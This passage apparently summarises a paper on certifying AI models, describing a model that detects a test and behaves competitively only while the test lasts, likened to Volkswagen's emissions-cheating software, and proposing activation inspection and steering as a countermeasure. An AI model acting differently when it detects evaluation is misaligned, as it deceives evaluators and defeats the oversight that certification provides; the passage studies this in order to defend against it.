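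A model may also detect the test and compete only while it lasts. The paper compares this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software reduced emissions only when it detected an official test. The paper suggests checking the model's internal activations for signs that it has detected a test, then altering them so that the model treats the situation as real. A firm that rents a model from a large provider can't access these activations, so the provider would have to take part in the certification.
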